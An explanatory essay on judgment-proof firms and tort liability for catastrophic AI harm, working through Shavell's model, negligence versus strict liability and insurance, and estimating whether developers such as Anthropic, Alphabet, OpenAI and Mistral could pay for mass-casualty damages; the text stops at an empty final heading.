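# Judgment-proof firms and the limits of after-the-fact liability for catastrophic AI harm

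## What does it mean for a firm to be judgment-proof?

A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award against it. Economists have studied the condition since the 1980s because it weakens one of the main ways societies control dangerous conduct, which is to let people act and then make them pay for the harm they cause. The problem matters for artificial intelligence because the firms that train AI models (developers) and the firms that put them to use (deployers) might cause damage that costs more than everything they own. Some researchers expect AI to pose risks too large for any insurer to cover.

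Shavell (1986) illustrates the idea in *The Judgment Proof Problem* with an injurer who owns $30,000 and causes an accident for which a court orders payment of $100,000. The injurer pays $30,000 and the victim goes without the other $70,000. Before the accident, the injurer could lose at most $30,000, whether the harm would come to $30,000, $100,000 or $10 million. Spending money to reduce a $10 million accident to a $100,000 one would therefore have saved the injurer nothing.

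Some lawyers reserve the term for people who own nothing. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, applied it to anyone who cannot pay a judgment in full. In that wider sense, how judgment-proof a firm is depends on the size of the possible harm relative to its assets and insurance. A young company that sells AI legal advice may be judgment-proof against fairly ordinary claims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes such services as a classic case, since early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the problem becomes relevant for a firm with considerable assets only in large catastrophes. Shavell's examples of harms that could exhaust a business's assets range from nightclub fires and spoiled food to oil spills and the release of radioactive substances.

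### What damages are for

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, usually for money. Its two generally accepted aims are to compensate victims, as far as money can, and to deter firms from causing accidents by making them expect to pay. Suppose a $5,000 valve would remove a one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 accident. A firm that must pay for the accident saves $10,000 on average by fitting the valve, so it will fit one even if no inspector tells it to. Shavell's injurer has $30,000 to lose, so the valve saves it only $3,000 on average, and it does better not to buy one.

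Economists put more weight on deterrence than on compensation, because ordinary insurance can also compensate victims, and far more cheaply. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cited estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Shavell concluded that if nobody needed deterring, it would be best to drop liability and leave compensation to insurers. A liability rule that pays some victims but changes no firm's behaviour therefore costs more than insurance without adding any deterrence.

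Courts apply two basic rules. Under negligence, also called fault-based liability, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. California's standard jury instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), define negligence as a failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm, and leave the jury to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule. Courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives or, in an example from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), keeping a pet tiger. Weil, a law professor, wants courts to apply strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI systems, while Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School,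 defends negligence as the main basis for AI cases.

Part of their disagreement depends on a distinction that Shavell developed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A firm's level of care is how much it spends or gives up to make an activity safer. Its level of activity is how much it engages in the activity, if at all. For an electric utility, training a nuclear plant's operators well is a matter of care, and building the plant is a matter of activity. Negligence cases mostly concern care. Weil points out that when a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed so large a vehicle. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for accidents that care cannot prevent, so they have no financial reason to drive less. Strict liability gives them one by making them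 pay for those accidents too.

Ramakrishnan doubts that the distinction is so sharp in practice. Releasing an AI model despite a serious remaining risk can count as too much activity, but it can just as naturally count as carelessness in releasing models. Pennsylvania's highest court has reasoned this way, holding that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems right that courts can reason this way, but it is unclear how often they will when the product is useful as well as dangerous.

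A shortage of assets distorts a firm's decisions about whether to take on a risky activity and how much to spend on safety. Shavell imagined a utility with $100 million in assets that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a nuclear plant it shouldn't build, and then spend too little on running it safely.

Damages also come in two kinds. Compensatory damages equal the harm the claimant suffered. American courts may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter, for outrageous conduct. This includes both malice and reckless indifference to the rights of others.

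### Why a company can owe more than it has

Courts measure compensatory damages by the victim's loss. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, explains that the rules of evidence keep the defendant's wealth out of that calculation. The award can therefore exceed what the defendant is able to pay.

When the defendant is a company, limited liability lets victims collect from the company but not from its shareholders, who can lose only what they invested. If a company worth $30 million loses a $100 million lawsuit, the victim cannot collect the remaining $70 million from the shareholders' houses, savings or other investments. The law also requires very little money to form a company. When Shavell surveyed the rules in 1986, American states typically set no minimum capital for a new corporation, and Kentucky had abolished a requirement of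 just $1,000.

An owner can further reduce the assets exposed to liability by dividing one business among many companies. The standard examples come from New York's taxi trade. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (New York Supreme Court, 1958), the owners of a fleet had formed 150 corporations. Instead of buying insurance, they had filed bonds that guaranteed up to $5,000 for injury to one person and $10,000 for injuries to several. The court inferred that they meant to limit any victim's recovery to the bond and the two cabs of the corporation involved in the accident, and to protect the cabs of the other 149 corporations.

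A similar arrangement came before the state's highest court eight years later, in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*. According to Caddell's summary of the case, William Carlton controlled ten corporations, each of which owned only two cabs, and each cab carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. Even the cabs were apparently mortgaged. Judge Keating wrote in dissent that Carlton had deliberately kept the corporations short of capital to avoid responsibility for accidents that a large fleet was bound to cause. Courts do sometimes make a shareholder or parent company pay for a corporation's wrongs, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but this is an exception. Companies in other trades could use the same technique, for example by placing a hazardous AI product in a subsidiary that owns little else.

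Bankruptcy law then settles who gets what remains. A secured lender, such as a bank with a mortgage on a building, has first claim on the property that backs its loan. Accident victims hold general unsecured claims, which rank below secured ones. If the company with $30 million had borrowed $20 million against its property, the lender would be repaid in full, and victims with $100 million of claims would share at most $10 million, or ten cents on the dollar, before lawyers and other creditors took their part. A firm that looks able to pay for an accident may be unable to because it has already promised its assets to someone else.

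The bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, shows how far a company's liabilities can exceed its ability to pay. The company faced at least $40 trillion of potential tort liabilities. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* recounts that, under the plan the bankruptcy court approved, some people with a potentially deadly addiction stood to receive as little as $3,500. Until the early twentieth century, many American states could imprison people who failed to pay tort judgments. Modern bankruptcy removed that threat, and a company's financial penalty is now limited to what it owns.

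### Where the idea came from

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi observed in 1970 that people with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses they would never bear. In *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, a 1983 comment in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, Summers analysed how injurers' care changes when they can escape paying. Shavell wrote a first version of *The Judgment Proof Problem* the same year. The article published in 1986 used a formal model to bring insurance into the analysis and to separate the effect on how carefully injurers act from the effect on how much they engage in the risky activity.

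For about two decades, economists treated "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof injurer" as synonyms. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguished them in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (2005). A disappearing defendant never comes to court, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to its source, while a judgment-proof injurer is found liable but cannot pay in full. A rich factory owner with an even chance of escaping detection expects to pay half of whatever harm the factory does, which is $50,000 for a $100,000 accident and $5 million for a $10 million accident. Worse accidents therefore still cost the owner more, whereas Shavell's injurer, who has only $30,000, pays that amount for either accident.

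Larger awards also affect the two problems differently. If courts double the damages, the factory owner's expected bill rises to the full amount of the harm, which is the standard economic argument for awarding more than a victim lost. But someone who cannot pay the original sum has no more to lose when the damages are doubled.

### Three sizes of harm

How far the harm exceeds the available money determines which remedies can work. In the mildest case, the harm is larger than the firm's assets but small enough for insurers to cover. Victims can then still be paid in full if the firm arranged enough coverage beforehand. Few judgment-proof firms will do so voluntarily because, as Trout notes, it is not in their interest to insure against liabilities that they would mostly never have to pay. Legislators can respond by requiring firms to prove they can pay, through insurance, a bond or minimum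 assets, before they do something dangerous. Insurance premiums can then make the firm bear, year by year, the cost of an accident that it could never pay for at once. This works only to the extent that the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones and charge them accordingly.

Harm can also exceed both the firm's assets and all the insurance that anyone would sell. In Weil's example, an AI system kills one million people, and damages of $1 million per death come to $1 trillion. Survivors could still sue, but the award would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible policy. A law requiring firms to insure would not close the gap, because no insurer would offer that much cover. Money for the victims would have to come from a wider pool or from the state. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes how governments have taken on this role for other dangers, by backing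 terrorism insurance and by promising to cover certain losses of nuclear power operators. Public money can compensate victims, but it gives the firm no reason to be careful unless the state charges for the protection according to the risk.

The most extreme harms would leave no court to hear a claim. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and Weil adds that a catastrophe well short of extinction might disrupt society enough to stop the legal system from working. Both these harms and the trillion-dollar disaster are uninsurable, meaning that neither the firm nor any insurer could pay for them, or that no court could enforce payment. A state fund might help the victims of the trillion-dollar disaster, but it would be useless if no courts or claimants were left. Trout calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and observes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

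Any incentive to avoid such a harm must therefore apply before the harm occurs. Weil would have courts award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a smaller accident that the firm can still pay for and that reveals the danger of an uninsurable one. Trout would have the government charge developers a fee, based on the estimated risk, each time they train a powerful model. The more familiar approach is to set rules before deployment, such as licences, safety standards, audits and stop orders. These bind a firm whether or not it has harmed anyone and regardless of its assets.

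## How do limited assets change how careful a firm is?

A firm that cannot pay for an accident in full still has assets to lose, so it takes some care. Shavell's 1986 model can be used to calculate how much care it takes and how far that falls short of what the danger warrants. He also found that negligence works better than strict liability when firms have limited assets, though later work has narrowed that finding considerably.

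### Shavell's model

Let x be what a firm spends on care, L the harm an accident would do, and p(x) the chance of an accident. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The best level of care for society, which economists call the efficient level, minimizes x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

Under strict liability, a firm that can pay for all the harm it causes bears the whole sum, x + p(x)L, so it chooses efficient care. A firm whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion like a certain loss of $1 billion, it minimises x + p(x)y instead.

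Suppose the probability of an accident is p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), where x is the firm's spending on precautions and all sums are in billions of dollars. This formula is an illustration and does not estimate any real AI risk. A firm that spends nothing has a 10% chance of an accident, and one that spends $1 billion has a 5% chance. Suppose also that the harm is $1 trillion (L = 1,000), as in Weil's case of an AI system that kills a million people, and that the firm owns $100 billion (y = 100).

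Care is efficient when one more dollar spent on it reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. With this formula, that happens when (1 + x)² = 0.1L. Efficient care therefore costs $9 billion and cuts the risk to 1%. The firm solves the same equation with y in place of L, spends about $2.2 billion, and leaves a risk of about 3.2%. Care and expected harm together cost society about $34 billion, compared with $19 billion if the firm took efficient care.

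If the harm is instead $100 trillion (L = 100,000), efficient care rises to $99 billion, but the firm still spends $2.2 billion because L is not in its calculation.

Poorer firms spend less on care, and a firm with $10 billion or less spends nothing. Legal costs can make this worse. Miceli and Segerson (2002) point out in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that if a firm's assets would not cover both sides' legal bills, victims gain nothing by suing, so the firm takes no care.

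Real firms also have reasons to be careful that the model leaves out, such as the fear of losing customers. Trout argues that these market forces reinforce liability when a product injures its buyers, but do too little to make firms careful about catastrophes that harm other people. The model therefore fits an AI disaster that hurts strangers better than it fits a chatbot that gives its users bad advice.

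### Why negligence holds up better

Suppose courts apply negligence and set the required level of care at the efficient $9 billion. If the firm spends that much, it owes nothing even if an accident happens. If it spends less, it risks its assets, and its best level of care is the one it would choose under strict liability. For the firm with $100 billion in assets, that means $2.2 billion of care plus an expected loss of $3.2 billion, or $5.3 billion in all. This is less than the $9 billion it would spend to meet the standard, so the firm doesn't meet it.

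A richer firm has more to lose by taking less care than the rule requires. With assets of $250 billion, its cheapest way to break the rule is to spend $4 billion on care and accept a 2% chance of losing everything. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the total is $9 billion, the same as the cost of complying. Firms with at least that much in assets therefore comply, even though $250 billion is only a quarter of what the accident would cost. Under strict liability, a firm with $250 billion would spend just $4 billion on care, because extra care would make an accident less likely but would not release the firm from paying if one happened.

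Shavell proved that this tipping point is always below the full harm. Its exact level depends on how quickly care reduces the risk. It is always a quarter of the harm with the formula used here, and about 37% in an example from *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2004). For a $100 trillion harm, a quarter is $25 trillion, far more than any company has. When the harm is that large compared with the firm's assets, both rules lead to the same inadequate care.

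Ganuza and Gomez propose requiring less care from poorer firms. The firm with $100 billion ignores a $9 billion standard because breaking it costs only $5.3 billion. If courts required just under $5.3 billion of care, the firm would comply, and its risk would fall from 3.2% to about 1.6%. But a company could then lower its standard by moving assets elsewhere, much as the New York taxi owners divided their cabs among many corporations.

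A more serious difficulty, which affects ordinary negligence too, is that the calculation above makes a careless firm pay for every accident it has. In practice, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note, a careless firm can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had taken proper care. In the example, proper care still leaves a 1% risk, so the firm with a 3.2% risk should expect to pay for only about two-thirds of its accidents. This lowers the cost of breaking the rule from $5.3 billion to $4.3 billion.

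This change removes the tipping point. A firm with $500 billion, which would have complied before, can now break the rule at a cost of about $8.1 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that, in the basic model, such firms take the same care as they would under strict liability until they can pay for the whole harm. *Soft Negligence And Cause In Fact* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2004), a reply to Ganuza and Gomez, shows that the softer standard fails for the same reason. Negligence keeps its advantage for this kind of risk only if courts make careless firms pay for some accidents that careful firms would also have had.

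### The case for strict liability

A court applying negligence must also work out how much care was reasonable. Suppose it accepts $4 billion of safety spending when the right amount is $9 billion. Even a firm that could pay for the whole trillion-dollar accident will then stop at $4 billion, since that is enough to escape liability. Under strict liability, the same firm would choose to spend $9 billion if it understood its own risks, and the court would not need to work out the right amount.

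This is a strong reason to prefer strict liability for new AI systems, where the developer probably knows far more about the risk than a court can learn at trial. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the related point that victims may be unable to prove what a developer did wrong because the systems are so complex. American courts faced a similar problem with manufactured goods in the mid-twentieth century and responded with strict product liability. But for design defects, the law has since moved back towards negligence, and a victim must usually show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. *Law Proofing the Future* suggests that liability without proof of fault is still a workable option for AI.

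Some kinds of care are also hard for courts to observe. A court can check whether a developer ran a standard set of safety tests much more easily than it can check how seriously the staff looked into a strange result. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan observe that economists usually treat such hidden precautions as part of the level of activity, because only strict liability gives firms a reason to take them.

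Negligence also gives a firm little reason to count expected harm when it decides whether to build or deploy a system. In the example, even a careful deployment costs society $19 billion, with $9 billion for care and $10 billion in expected harm. A firm that meets the negligence standard pays only for the care, so it will go ahead whenever it expects to earn more than $9 billion. The table compares the two rules for a $1 trillion harm, using the version of negligence in which careless firms pay for every accident. All sums are in billions of dollars, and the chance of an accident is in brackets.

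| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence | Gain needed to deploy, strict liability | Gain needed to deploy, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 (10%) | 0 (10%) | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.2 (3.2%) | 2.2 (3.2%) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 250 | 4 (2%) | 9 (1%) | 9 | 9 |
| 500 | 6.1 (1.4%) | 9 (1%) | 13.1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 9 (1%) | 9 (1%) | 19 | 9 |

Suppose society gains from a deployment exactly what the firm with $500 billion earns from it. If the deployment would earn $12 billion, the firm goes ahead under negligence, and society loses $7 billion, but the firm does not go ahead under strict liability. If the deployment would earn $30 billion, the firm goes ahead under either rule, and the extra care it takes under negligence saves society about $1.2 billion. For a firm of this size, strict liability's effect on bad deployments can therefore matter more than negligence's effect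 on care. A different formula could reverse that, but comparing the two rules only on care makes negligence seem better than it is.

Strict liability can also deter too much. A developer that must pay for all the harm may hold back a useful product if large benefits go to people who do not pay for it. The firm with $100 billion deploys under either rule because it gains $5.3 billion, although its deployment costs society about $34 billion.

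### Care that costs money

Shavell assumed that taking care does not use up the assets available to victims. This fits a driver who watches the road more closely, but firms mostly take care by spending money. When an AI developer pays outside experts to search a model for dangerous abilities before release, that money is gone by the time anyone sues.

A judgment-proof firm pays for care out of the same assets that victims would take after an accident, which makes care slightly cheaper for the firm. If an accident happens, the firm loses whatever it has not spent, so a dollar already spent on testing has cost it nothing. With a 3% chance of an accident, the firm in effect gets a discount of about three cents on each dollar. It therefore minimises x + p(x)(y − x), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and y is its assets before that spending. In the example, its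 spending rises from $2.16 billion to $2.18 billion.

MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, used this effect to challenge the preference for negligence. MacMinn found that when care costs money, a firm takes more of it under strict liability than under negligence. A negligent firm expects to pay less often if it is liable only for accidents that proper care would have prevented, so its discount on care is smaller. MacMinn's result reverses Shavell's ranking, but the difference is small in the example, where the firm spends about $16 million less under negligence than under strict liability, on a safety budget of more than $2 billion.

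The discount can even lead a firm to spend too much on care, as the economist T. Randolph Beard first showed in 1990. In the example, this happens only if the firm's assets are between $999 billion and about $1,009 billion, and the excess is at most about $50 million. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (Van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) likewise concluded that the effect needs quite specific assumptions and is probably too small to matter in practice.

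Risk aversion can produce a similar exception. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, considered injurers who dislike risk. One who owns slightly less than the harm could lose everything in an accident, while a much richer one would barely feel the same loss, so the poorer injurer may be more careful. This seems more relevant to a founder whose whole fortune is in one company than to a large corporation with many shareholders, and it does not help when the harm is many times what the injurer owns.

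### Making an accident smaller

Testing a model before release makes an accident less likely. Other measures limit the damage after one happens, as lifeboats do on a ship. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found that limited assets affect these measures differently. If a measure only reduces the size of the harm, a firm under strict liability will take either the efficient amount of care or none.

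Suppose a company's AI agents run other firms' computer systems, and there is a 1% chance that the agents will fail badly and do $1 trillion of harm. For $1.5 billion, the company could install a system that shuts down every agent within minutes and limits the harm to $50 billion. Society would benefit, because the total expected cost, including the price of the system, would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion.

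A company with $100 billion would still refuse to buy the shutdown system. Without it, the company faces a 1% chance of losing all $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. With it, the company pays $1.5 billion and still has a 1% chance of owing $50 billion, for an expected total of $2 billion. The company could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it does better by saving the $1.5 billion and going bankrupt if the larger one happens. It also wouldn't buy a partial system if an accident would still bankrupt it, since it would lose the same $100 billion either way.

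Under strict liability, this company installs the system only if it has at least $200 billion. Under negligence, it needs only $150 billion, because once it has installed the system it owes nothing for the remaining $50 billion of harm. Negligence keeps this advantage even though the causation rule limits what a careless company owes to the $950 billion of harm the system would have prevented, because that is still far more than the company has.

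Negligence is therefore more useful for measures that limit damage than for those that prevent accidents. Less demanding standards also work for limiting damage. The company with $100 billion would comply with a rule requiring a simpler shutdown system costing $900 million, even if that system only limited the harm to $200 billion.

Larger damages, by contrast, can make a firm less careful. Under strict liability, a company with $220 billion installs the full shutdown system because its total cost is $2 billion with the system and $2.2 billion without it. If courts doubled the damages, the smaller accident would cost the company $100 billion, and the total cost of installing the system and staying solvent would rise to $2.5 billion. The total cost of going without would stay at $2.2 billion, since the company cannot lose more than it has, so it would drop the system.

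A company that skips the shutdown system may then overspend on preventing accidents. If it has $160 billion in assets, it would lose all of them in an accident that the system could have limited to $50 billion. It may therefore test its agents more heavily than would make sense with the system in place. An inspector who saw only its testing budget could mistake it for a very safe company. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution*, confirm that firms overspend only on measures that make accidents less likely, never on those that only make accidents less severe.

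### Firms that victims cannot trace

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe disappearing defendants, who may escape payment because the injurer is unknown, the harm appears only years later, or the cause is too hard to prove. AI agents could create all three problems, especially if many firms use copies of the same model.

Suppose a firm could easily pay for $1 trillion of harm, but victims would trace the harm to it only one time in ten. It expects to pay $100 billion per accident, and in the basic model it spends $2.2 billion on care, the same as the traceable firm that owns $100 billion. If the harm rises to $100 trillion and the rich firm can still pay, it raises its spending to about $31 billion, while the firm with $100 billion still spends $2.2 billion.

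The difference matters for safety measures such as activity logs, which record what each AI agent did and which firm ran it. If logs made every accident traceable, the rich firm would raise its spending on care from $2.2 billion to the efficient $9 billion for a $1 trillion harm. The gain would be much smaller for a hard-to-trace firm that is also short of assets. A firm with $100 billion and a one-in-ten chance of being liable would pay only $10 billion per accident on average, so it spends nothing on care. Perfect logs would raise its spending only to $2.2 billion. Neither firm has a financial reason to keep such logs voluntarily, since they would mainly make it pay more often.

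Legal limits on damages can reduce a firm's care just as a shortage of assets does, even if the firm could pay in full. The American Oil Pollution Act of 1990, for example, capped the liability of an onshore facility at $350 million. Once a spill is certain to cost more than that, liability gives the operator no further reason to prevent a worse one. Firms can also limit their liability by contract. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* reports that many providers of AI legal services do so in their terms of service, which weakens their incentive to protect their own customers.

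### Why judgment-proof firms do not insure

Calabresi observed that people with few assets have little reason to insure. For example, if Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the injurer would never have borne.

The same reasoning applies to the firm with $100 billion that might do $1 trillion of harm. Assume that insurers charge only the average cost of claims, with no profit or expenses, and that they can check how careful the firm is. If the firm takes efficient care, full cover costs $10 billion a year, on top of the $9 billion it spends on safety. Without insurance, its safety spending and expected losses total $5.3 billion a year. Buying cover would more than triple its costs, and nine-tenths of the premium would protect victims rather than the firm.

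A smaller policy is no better for the firm. If it bought $500 billion of cover, a trillion-dollar accident would still bankrupt it, and all the insurer's money would go to victims. The firm benefits from insurance only if the policy is large enough to leave it with assets after the accident. Shavell proved that, in this model, a risk-neutral firm that cannot pay for the harm will never buy insurance, even at a fair price.

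Injurers who dislike risk may pay extra to avoid ruin, so whether they buy insurance depends on how much they own. Below a certain level of assets, they buy none. Above it, they buy full cover, provided that insurers can observe their care and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot do this, injurers need still more assets before insurance becomes worthwhile, and then they buy only partial cover. Full cover would leave them no reason to be careful, so insurers would charge a high premium for it.

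A negligence rule reduces demand for insurance further. A firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing, so it has no liability to insure, and meeting the standard is better for the firm than falling short and buying insurance. This assumes that everyone knows what the courts will require. Shavell noted that injurers who dislike risk might buy insurance if they were unsure whether a court would find them negligent, and AI developers have little case law to guide them.

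If the firm in the example bought full cover at a price that reflected its risk, it would deploy only if it stood to gain at least $19 billion, which is also the minimum gain that would make deployment worthwhile for society. This is the main advantage of making insurance compulsory.

Many large companies buy liability insurance, but this need not contradict Shavell's model, which has only one size of accident. Shavell acknowledged that when losses vary, a firm may sensibly buy some cover without insuring against the worst case. Trout adds that large firms often buy insurance for the services that come with it, such as claims handling and advice on preventing losses. An AI developer with an ordinary liability policy may therefore have little or no cover for the accidents that would bankrupt it.

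## Could an AI developer pay for a catastrophe it caused?

The market value of a developer's shares is the most its owners can lose, so it limits how much they would spend to avoid a disaster. Victims could collect a different and usually smaller sum, the assets left after secured lenders are paid. Insurance adds to that sum, up to the policy's limit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a good company for estimating all three amounts. It filed a prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and sold shares to the public the following month.

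### What Anthropic could lose, and what victims could take

Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading at $97, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists 13.1 billion shares, based on an amended prospectus, which gives $1.27 trillion at $97. Options and stock awards could add 2.8 billion shares and raise the valuation to about $1.5 trillion.

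The company also has an unusual amount of cash. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more at the end of June (Williams 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). The November share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Some of that went to existing shareholders, but under the amended prospectus, Anthropic itself was to sell 97% of the shares. If that split held, the company now has roughly $210 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever it has spent since the summer.

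However, Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, which is nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Most of the $800 billion is not yet a debt, because Anthropic hasn't received the computing, and some of the contracts are easy to leave. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

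These commitments could still reduce what victims recover. A bankrupt company can usually abandon such contracts, but its suppliers can then claim damages as general unsecured creditors, ranking equally with people injured in an accident. Suppose victims had claims of $137 billion and suppliers proved losses of $200 billion, a quarter of the commitments. If Anthropic had $210 billion to divide between them, both groups would receive about 62 cents on the dollar, and victims would get $85 billion. Victims of an accident several years from now might recover much less, because Anthropic may have spent the cash on computing by then. Williams estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending.

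Two details of Anthropic's financing affect how much would be left for victims. In June, lenders were arranging a $36 billion deal in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a newsletter from the trading platform Augment. It was unclear whether the deal had closed. Victims could not have the leased chips sold to pay their claims, because Anthropic would not own them. Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion on notes that rose in value along with its shares, and Mowshowitz explains that those notes have in effect already become shares. This helps victims, because noteholders would have competed with them for the company's assets, whereas shareholders are paid last.

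Victims might also take over the business. After the asbestos maker Johns-Manville entered bankruptcy in 1982, a trust for its victims received much of the reorganised company's stock. But an AI developer would probably not be worth much to its victims after a disaster. Trout points out that AI start-ups mostly own algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, all of which can lose value quickly when a company fails. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the most valuable people could leave. Most of the $1.3 trillion that shareholders could lose would therefore disappear rather than pass to victims.

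Insurance would add little to what a developer could pay. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

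Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings alone would be weak evidence. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) offers stronger evidence from a much smaller liability, reporting that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit, which could add to the claims on its assets after a disaster.

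Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of property and liability insurance in total. That much insurance would add only about a tenth to Anthropic's $210 billion.

### The price of mass-casualty harm

The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024 prices. Agencies use such figures to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people give up to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. At that price, the deaths alone would cost:

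- 10,000 deaths × $13.7 million = $137 billion
- 1,000,000 deaths × $13.7 million = $13.7 trillion

Courts in most American states, however, award damages for a death mainly to compensate the family for lost income and companionship, and the awards are often well below $13.7 million. Weil's example of a million deaths assumed $1 million for each. At that rate, 10,000 deaths would cost a developer $10 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its cash. But a firm that pays $1 million for a loss worth $13.7 million has too little reason to prevent it, even though it isn't judgment-proof. The $1 million figure is therefore a better guide to whether a firm could pay a court's award than to how careful it should be, for which the $13.7 million figure is better.

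Losses from cyberattacks vary widely. The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. A developer whose model helped the attackers would probably owe only part of such a sum. American courts often reject claims from strangers who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, and the developer could argue that the attackers were to blame.

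At $13.7 million per death, $20 billion of insurance would cover about 1,500 deaths. Anthropic's estimated cash would cover about 15,000 deaths if no other creditor claimed any of it, and its whole market value equals the liability for about 95,000.

### Richer and poorer developers

Alphabet, Google's parent company, could pay more than Anthropic. In mid-2025 Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and market values in the trillions. Alphabet also earns money from advertising and other businesses that have customers whether or not its AI models succeed. It could probably pay in full for 10,000 deaths, but it could not pay for a million, which would cost $13.7 trillion, several times its market value.

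It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could pay. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Even if it still had all of the money it raised, it could not quite cover 10,000 deaths at $13.7 million each, and developers that are building computing capacity spend quickly. OpenAI might raise more after an accident, but investors would have to accept that most of their money would go to victims.

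Smaller developers have far less. When Trout wrote, the American start-up Imbue had annual revenue below $10 million and a valuation of about $1 billion. Mistral, a French company that lets anyone download many of its models, had annual revenue of about $30 million and a valuation of about $6 billion. Even if victims could turn all of Mistral's 2025 valuation into cash, it would compensate for fewer than 450 deaths.

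Releasing a model for download makes this mismatch worse. Millions of people can run a copy without paying the developer anything, so the harm the model might do can grow while the developer's assets stay the same. A small company that deploys somebody else's model could also cause more harm than it can pay for if it gives an AI agent control of expensive or dangerous equipment.

The table sets these companies against the two mass-casualty harms. The sums come from different dates, and the last two columns ignore competing creditors.

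| Company | Market value | Money victims might reach | 10,000 deaths ($137 billion) | One million deaths ($13.7 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Trillions (2025) | Hundreds of billions (2025) | Probably paid in full | A few per cent |
| Anthropic | $1.3 trillion (November 2026) | About $210 billion | Paid in full | About 1.5% |
| OpenAI | $852 billion (March 2026) | At most $122 billion from its last known funding round | At most 89% | Less than 1% |
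| Mistral | $6 billion (2025) | Less than $6 billion | Less than 5% | Less than 0.05% |

### Trout's test of $20 billion

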